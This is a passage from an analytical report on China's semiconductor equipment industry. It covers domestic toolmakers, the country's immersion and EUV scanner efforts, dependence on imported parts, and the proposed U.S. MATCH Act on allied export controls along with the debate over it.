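| First quarter of 2026 | $11.0 billion | $36.6 billion | 30% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.9 billion | $40.5 billion | 29% |

China's share has fallen because other countries are buying more. Its own purchases in the first half of 2026 were about 6% higher than a year earlier, while sales in Taiwan rose by 90% in 2025 as companies built capacity for AI chips. Chinese orders also vary a lot from quarter to quarter. They jumped by 28% in the third quarter of 2025 from the quarter before, according to Evertiq (2025), so the 43% for that quarter was a temporary peak.

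Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment rose to $48.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier, SEMI reported (EconoTimes, *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion*, 2026). To keep its 29% share, China would have had to spend about $14.4 billion that quarter, a fifth more than in the second. SEMI expects China to remain the largest buyer through 2028.

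These totals include machines that Chinese factories buy from Chinese suppliers. By one count, 23% of Chinese companies' spending on new equipment in 2025 went to domestic toolmakers. If that share applies to SEMI's $49.3 billion, imports were about $38 billion. But SEMI compiles its figures from its own members and a Japanese association, so it may miss some Chinese toolmakers. If it missed all of them, the whole $49.3 billion would be imports, so the true figure is probably between the two.

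China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The fall is partly due to rapid sales growth elsewhere. ASML expects total revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, and China was still its third-largest market for new machines in the third quarter, according to 박 (2026), in *ASML "2028년까지 반도체 장비 공급 부족"…韓 최대 시장*.

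### Why the domestic share can be 23% or 35%

The 23% comes from ijiwei, a Chinese firm that analyses the chip industry, which also published a figure of 35%. 이 (2026) explains in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* that the 23% is a share of the money spent on new equipment, while the 35% is a share of the machines installed in Chinese factories. Both use data for 2025.

The two figures are compatible if Chinese machines are cheaper. If a factory installs 100 machines, 35 of them Chinese, and those 35 account for 23% of the bill, the average Chinese machine costs about 55% as much as the average imported one. Chinese companies may charge less for similar machines, but they also sell mostly the cheaper kinds. A scanner costs far more than a cleaning tool, and nearly all the expensive scanners come from ASML.

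The 35% probably counts machines installed during the year rather than all the machines in China's factories. It was 25% a year earlier, and the share of all installed machines can't normally change that fast. If a stock of 100 machines, 25 of them Chinese, grew to 120 in a year, it would need 42 Chinese machines to reach 35%, so 17 of the 20 new ones would have to be Chinese. With 23% of the spending, those 17 would each cost about a twentieth as much as each of the three imports. Tom's Hardware, citing China's semiconductor industry association, describes 35% as the domestic share of purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier and above Beijing's target of 30%.

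The domestic share, whether measured by number of machines or by value, is a poor guide to what China could make on its own. A factory with 95 Chinese machines and five foreign scanners is 95% domestic by number, but it could not print any chips without the scanners. The share by value also depends on prices. ASML has agreed new prices with its main customers, mostly taking effect from 2028. If Chinese buyers also have to pay more, that share will fall even if they buy the same machines.

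The share of machines that factories buy from domestic companies can be a poor measure of a country's chipmaking ability. South Korean factories get only about 20% of their machines from Korean companies, according to 이, well below the Chinese figure, yet they lead the world in HBM. They can buy the best machine for each step from whoever makes it. China's rising domestic share reflects better Chinese machines, but also restrictions on foreign ones and a worldwide shortage of equipment.

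Since the end of 2025, the government has required companies adding factory capacity in China to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers. If officials measure that half by the number of machines rather than their value, a company could comply by buying many cheap domestic tools and still spend most of its money abroad.

### Tool by tool

The percentages of Chinese purchases in the table are for 2025 and come from Tom's Hardware. The world market shares are the CSET and Envalith figures given earlier.

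| Machine | Main Chinese makers | How far they have got | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | AMEC, Naura, SiCarrier | over 40% of Chinese purchases | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Deposition | Naura, SiCarrier | over 40% of Chinese purchases, but very little atomic layer deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research |
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | ACM's sales reached $901 million in 2025 | Screen, Tokyo Electron |
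| Polishing | Hwatsing | Chinese makers had almost 11% of the world market in 2023 | Applied Materials, Ebara |
| Ion implantation | Kingstone, CETC | no figure | Applied Materials, Axcelis |
| Inspection and measurement | SiCarrier, Skyverse | 25% of Chinese purchases | KLA |
| Coating and developing | Kingsemi | no figure | Tokyo Electron, with 91% of the world market |
| Lithography | SMEE, Aishengna | 18% of Chinese purchases, mostly for older chips and packaging; 90 nm-class on sale, 28 nm-class in testing | ASML, Nikon |

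Only the lithography row includes a process node, because the scanner sets the finest pattern a line can print. Etching and deposition machines are harder to rank by node. A machine on a 28 nm line counts the same toward the shares as one on a 7 nm line, and SMIC doesn't publish which machines it uses for N+3, so "over 40%" can't be read as the Chinese share of the equipment used to make Huawei's Ascend chips.

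CSET's world market shares are a check on the Chinese figures. Chinese companies took 11% of world revenue from dry etching machines in 2024. China bought 42% of the world's chipmaking equipment. If it bought the same share of etching machines, and the Chinese companies made all their sales at home, they had about 26% of the Chinese market by value. The same calculation gives 17% for deposition. Chinese companies grew quickly in 2025, but a jump from 17% to over 40% in one year is unlikely. The higher figures are probably based on the number of machines instead of their value, as the overall 35% seems to be.

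For atomic layer deposition, the calculation gives less than 3%. That is a serious weakness, because SMIC's multipatterning depends on very even films, and this method produces the most even ones. Some of the imports come from outside the United States and Japan. Analysts at two brokerages expect CXMT's expansion to bring more business to Jusung Engineering, a South Korean company whose main products are atomic layer deposition machines (권, 2026, *주성엔지니어링, 3분기 영업익 5배로…차세대 장비 성장 주목*).

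Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching, deposition and cleaning. Chinese factories may be filling up first with the domestic machines that are easiest to develop. Most of the eight leading Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.8% and 69% in the first half of 2026. The largest, Naura, took in 27.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, about four and a half times its revenue for all of 2020, and has orders stretching into 2027.

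Tom's Hardware's ranking of Naura as the world's fifth-largest toolmaker for 2025, ahead of KLA, is doubtful. TechInsights ranked KLA fifth that year, and Naura's revenue over three quarters was only about $4 billion.

SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with close links to Huawei, is the most ambitious of the newer companies. The United States blacklisted it in December 2024. Three months later it showed around 30 machines for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a trade fair in Shanghai. By September 2025 it reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan of orders. Orders are better evidence of progress than a display, but a factory can still spend a long time testing a new machine before relying on it.

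In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design software company Empyrean jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were arguing for the government to merge companies, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses. The government appears to agree with at least part of their case, since it is redirecting a $47.5 billion state chip fund towards lithography and design software.

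### The first Chinese immersion scanners

For years China pinned its hopes for lithography on SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment), a state-owned company. The most advanced scanner SMEE sells, the SSA600 series, uses 193 nm light without water under the lens and is used for 90 nm-class chips. In 2023 SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28 nm-class chips, but according to Tom's Hardware no factory ever used it, and state media deleted a report that it had succeeded.

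A contract from December 2025 gives a better idea of what SMEE can deliver. The government agreed to pay it about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. Overlay is how closely a machine can line up a new layer with the one below. ASML's best immersion scanner achieves 2.5 nm. In the double-patterning example earlier, the gaps between lines were 20 nm wide, so an error of 15 nm would nearly close them.

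The more promising machine came from Yuliangsheng, a company founded in Shanghai in 2022 and affiliated with SiCarrier. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner, code-named Mount Everest, and hoped to use it on production lines from 2027. The paper compared the scanner with an ASML model from 2008. Yuliangsheng is believed to have delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025, though no company has confirmed this.

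On 27 July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners and planned to produce about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A day later Potkin, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has since taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, and it shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

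ASML supplies about 130 immersion scanners a year and has an estimated 98.7% of the market. Aishengna's planned output would be about 4% of ASML's in 2026 and 15% in 2027. The first machines should go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

The evidence for all this is thin. Corporate records confirm Aishengna's owners, capital and address. The claims about its machines come from a few unnamed people, and nobody has shown a machine in public or published its speed or overlay. Potkin's source called the work mass production, but also said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

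Aishengna's scanner reportedly prints 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm, or in theory 5 nm, with multipatterning. That is plausible on paper, because a Chinese machine with the same light and an equally good lens would have the same physical limit as ASML's. But multipatterning requires the scanner to line up many exposures on the same wafer, thousands of times a day. JP Morgan's analysts, quoted by Potkin, similarly said that building a few scanners doesn't show that they are accurate, fast and reliable enough for mass production.

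Testing will take months even if it goes well. Engineers have to install the machine, adjust it and check that its layers line up with those printed on the factory's ASML scanners. Then they run real wafers and see how many chips work. An advanced wafer takes about six months to make at SMIC, so if a scanner delivered in December 2026 started on real wafers immediately, the first full results would come around June 2027. Any serious fault would mean another round of testing. SMIC's target for the Yuliangsheng machine allowed more than a year between the first tests and production.

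### What twenty scanners could do

Five or 20 machines are far fewer than ASML's 130, but ASML supplies the whole world, while Huawei needs a limited number of wafers. The estimates above suggest that the 2026 Ascends require roughly 6,000 to 11,000 wafers a month. The table shows how many 7 nm-class wafers the Chinese scanners could process if each wafer needed 32 exposures, the middle of the estimate in *The Fab visualizations*. The two slower cases are assumptions because Aishengna's real figures are unknown.

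| Speed, and share of the time the machine runs | Wafers a month per scanner | Five scanners | Twenty scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 wafers an hour, 80% (ASML's top speed) | 6,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 100 wafers an hour, 60% | 1,400 | 6,800 | 27,000 |
| 50 wafers an hour, 30% | 340 | 1,700 | 6,800 |

Twenty slow and unreliable scanners could thus print roughly enough wafers for Huawei's AI chips, provided the chips worked. They might manage more wafers, because factories print some of the 32 layers on simpler machines. Poor overlay is a greater danger than low output, because it would ruin chips however many wafers the scanners could process. The number of scanners matters more for ordinary chips and memory than for the Ascends. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT need hundreds of thousands of wafers a month for those products, and 20 scanners could replace only a small part of what ASML supplies.

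SMIC doesn't need the Chinese scanners to replace its ASML machines immediately. While the ASML machines keep running, any Chinese scanners that pass their tests add capacity. The Chinese scanners would matter much more if Western governments stopped ASML from selling or servicing scanners in China.

### The EUV programme

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a working prototype of an EUV machine early that year. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet printed a wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, more than 3,000 researchers work on the programme. Huawei coordinates it, and SMEE is responsible for assembling the parts.

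Generating the light is one of the hardest problems. In the usual method, a powerful laser hits drops of molten tin and turns them into plasma, which gives off EUV light. Mirrors then carry the light to the wafer, but even the best ones absorb about 30% of it at each reflection, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors. If the source is weak, very little light reaches the wafer and each exposure takes longer.

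Chinese teams are far behind ASML in the power of their EUV light sources. The sources in ASML's production machines produce about 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a method that combines a laser with an electric discharge. Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, presented a 15-watt source in October 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*).

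ASML's newest machines print about 230 wafers an hour. If speed were proportional to the light source's power, the same machine would print about 38 an hour with a 100-watt source and about six with a 15-watt source. The real numbers would be somewhat higher, because part of the time is spent moving wafers, which a weak source doesn't slow down. But at about six an hour, running day and night, the machine would make only about 4,200 exposures a month, enough for fewer than 500 wafers at nine EUV exposures each.

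Efficiency is another difficulty. A team led by Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. Ignoring other losses, a 600-watt source would need a laser of about 17.5 kilowatts at 3.42% efficiency, compared with about 11 kilowatts at 5.5%. The larger laser costs more, uses more power and puts more heat into the machine. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to replace the laser and tin with a particle accelerator, but it would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around, and the idea is still an academic project.

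Forecasts of when China will have a working machine differ by a decade or more, partly because they refer to different things:

- Beijing wants the Shenzhen machine to produce chips by 2028.
- Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.
- Langdao Silex expects to sell its light source in three to five years, so between late 2029 and late 2031. A customer would still need the rest of the scanner.
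- The experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could develop a commercially viable machine within the next ten years.

China could make a first chip with its own EUV machine many years before it has one that a factory can use profitably. ASML sent its first EUV test machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with EUV only in 2019. China already knows that the method works and how ASML did it, and it can hire people with experience. But it has to develop mirrors, masks and light sources that ASML could order from specialists. A first chip around 2030 seems possible, but Huawei shouldn't count on domestic EUV for the chips it plans to make up to that year.

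Past announcements are another reason for caution. Chinese media claimed in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source ever confirmed this. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that he had not yet heard of mass production with an earlier Chinese scanner that had caused similar excitement. He thought the announcements might be meant to persuade Washington and its allies that their restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. These motives help explain why a 15-watt source made the news, though they don't show that the prototypes are fake.

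### Parts and chemicals

Machines made in China also need imported parts. Tom's Hardware reports that Aishengna gets many of the critical components for its scanners from Japan, and that delays at component suppliers are limiting the company's 2026 output to about five scanners. Its target of 20 for 2027 depends on a domestic parts industry that doesn't exist yet.

Optics and lasers are the hardest parts of a DUV scanner to replace. A tiny flaw in a lens shifts or blurs part of the pattern on every chip, and makers have to polish and align many large lenses so that the lenses correct one another's errors. ASML's only supplier of these lenses is Zeiss. The laser has to fire thousands of pulses a second for months, all of the same colour and strength. Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton make nearly all the lasers that meet this standard. A scanner maker that lost access to these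 parts would have to redesign much of its machine around whatever replacements it could get.

Etching and deposition machines have less exotic parts, but some are just as necessary. These machines work in a vacuum, so they need pumps that can handle corrosive gases continuously and valves that close tightly without shedding particles onto the wafer. Edwards of Britain and Ebara of Japan are leading makers of the pumps, and VAT of Switzerland is the best-known maker of vacuum valves. If Naura installs a foreign pump in one of its etching machines, the whole machine still counts as Chinese in the 23% and 35% figures.

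Chinese factories also depend on imported photoresist, which they use up and have to keep buying. Japanese companies make most of the advanced types. A factory can keep a scanner for 20 years, but photoresist usually lasts less than a year in storage, so China can't stockpile it the way it stockpiled HBM. Multipatterning uses more photoresist because every extra exposure needs another coat. Switching to a new resist is also slow. Even a small difference in how it reacts to light changes the width of the lines, so engineers have to adjust the exposure and etching steps and retest the results.

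### What "90% domestic" means

In November 2026 SMEE said that Chinese suppliers provided more than 90% of the key components in its scanners for processing wafers, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Such figures only measure where parts come from, and a machine with a high domestic share can still perform badly. Langdao Silex also claims 90% for its light source, which has a fortieth of the power of ASML's.

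SMEE's 90% is also hard to check, because the company decides which components are "key" and how to count them. If a scanner has 200 key components and 190 are Chinese, SMEE can correctly claim 95%, but the other ten may include the laser and the lenses that are hardest to make, which SMEE needs to finish the machine. By value, the same scanner might be only half Chinese. A component from a Chinese supplier can also contain foreign parts, such as a Japanese sensor inside a Chinese wafer stage.

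It also matters which scanner SMEE is talking about. Its proven machines are for 90 nm-class and older chips. These chips tolerate larger errors in the scanner's lenses and moving parts, so more Chinese companies can make good enough components. Aishengna's immersion scanner needs far greater precision and still relies on Japanese parts. China may therefore be able to build an older type of scanner almost entirely by itself but still need imports for the type that prints Huawei's chips.

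## Whether stricter equipment controls would slow China or speed up its toolmakers

China's factories still depend on foreign scanners, parts and photoresist, so Western governments could tighten their controls much further. Supporters of tighter controls think the Western lead is shrinking because Dutch and Japanese companies still sell and service machines in China that American companies are barred from selling or servicing there. ASML and other critics reply that stricter bans would make China build its own machines sooner. The Dutch government also says Washington should not decide what Dutch companies export.

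### The case that the lead is leaking

In April 2026 Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) argues that many of today's controls apply to named companies, which can buy through a subsidiary or a front company instead. It also argues that when an American toolmaker has to refuse a Chinese order, a Dutch or Japanese competitor may be free to take it.

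ASML's accounts support the second complaint. China provided 29.1% of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €9.5 billion. That share has since dropped to about a fifth, mainly because ASML is selling far more elsewhere. ASML expects total revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, and a fifth of that would still be about €9 billion.

Chris McGuire, who endorsed the bill, says China has used the gaps to buy "hundreds of billions of dollars' worth" of advanced tools. That looks too high unless he is counting many years. SEMI puts total equipment sales in China at about $99 billion for 2024 and 2025 combined, including machines for older chips and some from Chinese suppliers. McGuire also says, more plausibly, that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second largest Japanese one and the third largest American one.

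### What the MATCH Act would do

The first House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), is a draft dated 27 March. It would work in four steps:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment that China can't make in high volume and to the standard of the market leader. They also list the Chinese factories to which the strictest rules apply.
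2. American diplomats have until day 150 to persuade allied governments to ban the sale and servicing of the listed equipment throughout China, and to apply a wider ban to the listed factories.
3. If an ally hasn't done so by then, the United States imposes the bans itself through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. It can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps.
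4. Washington can lift its own bans on an ally's exports once that ally has matched them. The whole law expires after five years.

ChinaTalk wrote that the bill would make the controls almost immutable. That is an exaggeration because the March draft includes a five-year expiry, though five years is still longer than a presidential term.

The draft requires the list to include all immersion DUV scanners, however imprecise, and the deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in HBM. The ban would apply everywhere in China except in factories that foreign companies already own, so a chipmaker couldn't avoid it by ordering through a company that isn't blacklisted. The draft also named cryogenic etching tools, which cut very deep holes at low temperatures and matter most for flash memory. An amendment later dropped them, which helps YMTC, the flash memory maker,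 but makes little difference to Huawei's AI processors.

The stricter factory rules apply to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, with all their subsidiaries. For these companies, the ban would extend to almost anything containing American technology, including spare parts. The March draft applies the same rules to every Chinese toolmaker. This clause has attracted less attention than the scanner ban, but it would cut off imported parts for the machines China wants to use as substitutes.

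ASML supplies about 130 immersion scanners a year. If China buys a fifth of them, matching its share of ASML's sales, a countrywide ban would deprive Chinese factories of about 26 a year. The number is probably higher, because China can't buy EUV machines and spends its whole scanner budget on older types. Aishengna, a state-backed company in Shanghai, hopes to make 20 immersion scanners in 2027, but no outsider knows how well its machines work.

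For AI chips, the clause on through-silicon vias could matter as much as the one on scanners. Huawei is short of HBM, and CXMT plans to expand from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. A ban would force CXMT to equip most of that expansion with Chinese machines, though it wouldn't remove the tools the company already has. Etching and deposition are two of the areas where Chinese toolmakers have done best, so the ban might delay CXMT without stopping it.

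The long deadline gives Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment. When Washington gave months of warning about its HBM controls, Chinese companies bought 7 million stacks from Samsung in the final month alone. Officials who want the extra 90 days would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling. Any rush would also be limited because ASML can't raise its output of scanners as quickly as Samsung could ship memory it had trouble selling elsewhere.

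### Where the bill stood on 9 December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act as a separate bill, but its supporters then tried to attach it to the defence act that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In August American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to include it, along with a bill to restrict chip exports and another to make companies track their chips. The White House opposed all three at the time, according to Semafor, and so did much of the tech industry.

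The controversy over smuggled Nvidia chips helped the supporters in the autumn. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed to add the three bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to the next year.

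The text of the defence bill came out later that day with the MATCH Act in it. McGuire said in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) that lawmakers had softened the act, but that it would still forbid the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the act also presses allies to stop servicing machines in Chinese chip factories.

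On 9 December the bill was due before the House Rules Committee, and both chambers still had to vote on it. If the president signed it at the end of December with the 150-day deadline still in it, allies would have until late May 2027, or late August with the extension.

### Running the machines without their makers

ChinaTalk thinks the servicing ban would have more effect than any other part of the bill. A sales ban only stops Chinese factories from growing, while a servicing ban could shrink the capacity they already have.

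The March draft's definition of servicing covers all the daily work that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers do in Chinese factories, from preventive maintenance to replacing worn parts. It also covers remote help, software updates, training and even advice on good maintenance.

Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would be inoperable within a year without this support. That is a strong claim, because a factory would lose 95% of its scanners in 12 months only if more than one in five of those still working failed permanently each month. If one in 20 failed each month, 54% would still be running after a year, and if one in ten failed, 28% would. Engineers can also use parts from failed machines to keep others running.

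A similar restriction has kept the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA out of China's advanced factories since October 2022. Three years later, SMIC brought its N+3 process into production, with more deposition and etching steps per wafer than before. SMIC probably used some American machines to do this, and if so, it must have found ways to maintain them. That counts against the idea that a factory stops when the manufacturer's engineers leave.

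But SMIC had help that it might not have in future. Tokyo Electron could still sell it etching and deposition machines and service them, and Chinese companies make both types. The only suppliers of immersion scanners are ASML and, a distant second, Nikon, and the bill would cover both.

Replacing the engineers would be the easier part. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit locally, often through Chinese subcontractors, though ASML flies in specialists for some difficult repairs. ChinaTalk expects Chinese factories to hire these local engineers at higher salaries. A servicing ban could even help China's scanner makers by putting engineers who know ASML's machines on the job market.

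ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to tell whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still supply replacement lasers for DUV scanners. But the March draft seems fairly clear on this, since it covers components and foreign products with any American content. Enforcement is more in doubt, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to do little more than the minimum.

Without those two suppliers, a factory could turn to Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese maker of the same kind of laser, or to unauthorised vendors, who often work from leaked designs. A copied pump or valve may be good enough, but a laser has to be far more exact. The factory would also have to make the new laser work with ASML's control software without ASML's help.

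Another reason lithography is the hardest case is that it tolerates little drift. An etching machine that has drifted slightly may still make usable chips on less demanding layers. But SMIC's tightest layers need several patterns to land within a few nanometres of one another, so yields would start to fall long before the scanners stopped working. New Chinese scanners wouldn't solve this quickly, because the layers they print have to line up with those printed by the fab's ASML machines.

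How soon stricter controls would affect Huawei depends on how much capacity SMIC can spare. Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips need roughly 6,000 to 11,000 wafers a month. If Nikkei Asia's sources are right that China's advanced output was just under 20,000 wafers a month, the Ascends need 30% to 55% of that. The table is based on the assumptions that scanners limit SMIC's output, yields stay the same and SMIC always gives Ascends priority over other chips.

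| Scanners that fail for good each month | Working after one year | Time until Ascend output has to fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | about one to two years |
| 10% | 28% | about six months to a year |
| 20% | 7% | about three to five months |

If SemiAnalysis's larger estimate of capacity is right, Huawei's AI chips would be safe for longer, because phone chips and other Chinese designers' processors would lose their wafers first. A servicing ban would therefore hurt Chinese chipmaking in general before it hurt Huawei's AI business, though falling yields would make both happen sooner.

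### The backfire argument

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in January 2023 that if Chinese companies couldn't buy the machines, they would develop them themselves, though it would take time.

A new chipmaking tool gets better by running in a real factory, where engineers find its faults and the maker fixes them. This takes years, and a factory that can buy from Lam Research or ASML has no good reason to put up with a worse machine in the meantime. A ban on foreign tools gives it a reason, and the Chinese toolmaker then gets the orders, money and detailed complaints that would have gone to its foreign rival.

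If the October 2022 controls had this effect, Chinese toolmakers should have grown faster afterwards. The table compares the annual-report revenue of Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, with SEMI's figures for all equipment sales in China.

| Year | Naura's revenue | Growth | Equipment sales in China | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.1 billion yuan | | $18.7 billion | |
| 2021 | 9.7 billion yuan | 60% | $29.6 billion | 58% |
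| 2022 | 14.7 billion yuan | 52% | $28.3 billion | −5% |
| 2023 | 22.1 billion yuan | 50% | $36.6 billion | 29% |
| 2024 | 29.8 billion yuan | 35% | $49.5 billion | 35% |

Naura grew very quickly after the October 2022 controls, but no faster than before. It outgrew the Chinese market by the most in 2022, and most of that year's revenue must have come from orders placed before the controls, because toolmakers usually record a sale months after the order. By 2024 Naura was only keeping pace with the market. Chinese chipmakers had reacted to the controls by buying foreign machines while they still could, which temporarily left less of their spending for Chinese ones.

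One company is weak evidence, and Naura also sells equipment to solar and other industries. October 2022 is also an imperfect baseline because China already faced restrictions. It had been unable to buy ASML's EUV machines since 2019, Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, and Washington blacklisted SMIC in December of that year. The fast growth of 2021 and 2022 may be partly a response to those earlier measures.

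The share of Chinese machines in Chinese factories rose from about 10% in 2022 to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. This is the critics' most impressive number, but the series starts in the year of the controls, so it can't show whether the rise sped up. It also seems to count machines rather than their value.

Beijing's policy is much older than the controls. The government set up SMEE, its scanner maker, in 2002 and its first national chip fund in 2014, and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. The chip fund has had three rounds:

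| Round | Year | Size | Increase on the round before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | about 139 billion yuan | |
| Second | 2019 | about 204 billion yuan | 47% |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | 69% |

The third round is about 45 billion yuan ($6 billion) larger than it would have been if the old trend had continued. The controls plausibly explain the difference, but most of the round's money would probably have come anyway. The fund also doesn't include local subsidies, tax breaks and cheap loans, which may have changed more.

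### What would show that the controls caused it

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of American policy from those of Chinese policy, since both changed at once. A better test would compare the factories of blacklisted companies such as SMIC with those of unlisted companies making similar chips. If the blacklisted companies switched to Chinese tools faster, the controls would be the likely cause. If both groups switched at the same pace, Beijing's policy would be the better explanation. The test would need each factory's purchases from before 2020, and it gets harder from the end of 2025, when Beijing began to require half of the equipment for new capacity to be Chinese.

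Comparing types of machine also tests the argument that controls speed up China's toolmakers. Controls cover advanced etching, deposition, inspection and lithography tools, so if the argument were right, all four should have moved ahead. In 2025 Chinese makers had over 40% of purchases in etching and deposition, but 25% in inspection and 18% in lithography, mostly in simple scanners. The ban on EUV machines is the oldest and strictest control, and China has responded with a large programme that hasn't yet printed a wafer. Controls do seem to increase China's effort, but how soon that effort succeeds depends much more on how hard the machine is to make.

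Huawei is the critics' best example. It bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion worth in 2024, and it has close links to SiCarrier, the most ambitious new Chinese toolmaker. It's hard to believe that Huawei would have gone into chipmaking on this scale if it could still order from TSMC. But it lost access to TSMC because of the 2020 restrictions on chips made for Huawei, so its example only partly applies to controls on equipment.

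The MATCH Act would add to existing controls, and Chinese toolmakers are already growing as fast as they can. Its critics therefore have to show that further bans would speed them up. Their argument has some merit for etching and deposition. ChinaTalk considers Chinese machines close to good enough for advanced chips, and a ban on Tokyo Electron's sales to China would hand its customers there to Naura and AMEC. But Naura's orders already stretch into 2027, so extra demand might only lengthen the wait for its machines.

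The argument is weaker for lithography. SMIC is already testing Chinese scanners and would buy good ones if it could. A shortage of components, many of them Japanese, is holding Aishengna back. If the bill kept its clause on Chinese toolmakers and Japan went along with it, Aishengna would gain customers but lose the parts it needs to serve them. Over ten years or more, China might still end up with a stronger industry than if it had kept buying from ASML. Before 2030, a ban on scanners and their parts seems much more likely to slow China than to speed it up.

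### Whose exports?

The Dutch government's public case against the Match Act is mostly about who decides Dutch export policy. Before leaving for Washington, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told reporters, "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," according to Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026). He had already lobbied there in June, and NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) called that the second Dutch visit in a short time. In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

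Prime Minister Rob Jetten also calls the bill unnecessary, given the existing rules. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026, partly to show Congress that it was a reliable partner. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has sided with the Dutch and said allies should agree on export limits through consultation.

ChinaTalk cites a 1982 dispute as a warning. The Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, but European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington gave up within months. The comparison is imperfect because Europeans thought they needed the gas, while a ban on scanner sales threatens a company's revenue rather than a country's energy supply. Washington has also negotiated with the Dutch and the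 Japanese for years, and both have tacitly let it use the Foreign Direct Product Rule against smugglers. ASML has less room to defy an American order than the pipeline companies had, because it makes part of its machines in California and Connecticut.

Still, the bill would work much better if allies agreed to it. Dutch and Japanese officials can inspect their own companies more easily than American officials can. A government that feels coerced could comply only formally and leave the inspections to Washington. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would break the alliance, since it has survived American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO.

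### The cost to ASML and the risk of retaliation

China bought 33% of ASML's new machines by value in 2025 and about 20% in 2026. Its share for 2025 falls to 29.1% when servicing is included, because China accounts for a smaller share of ASML's servicing revenue.

Estimates of what the bill would cost ASML differ by almost a factor of two:

- When the senators announced it, the investment research firm Morningstar put €5 billion to €7 billion of Chinese sales at risk. That is 11% to 16% of the revenue ASML expects for 2026.
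- In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, gave a figure of up to $9 billion, or roughly €8 billion. That is nearly everything ASML now earns in China.
- In early December JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's revenue in 2028 by 10%, because it expected Chinese demand for the less advanced machines to dry up if the bill passed.

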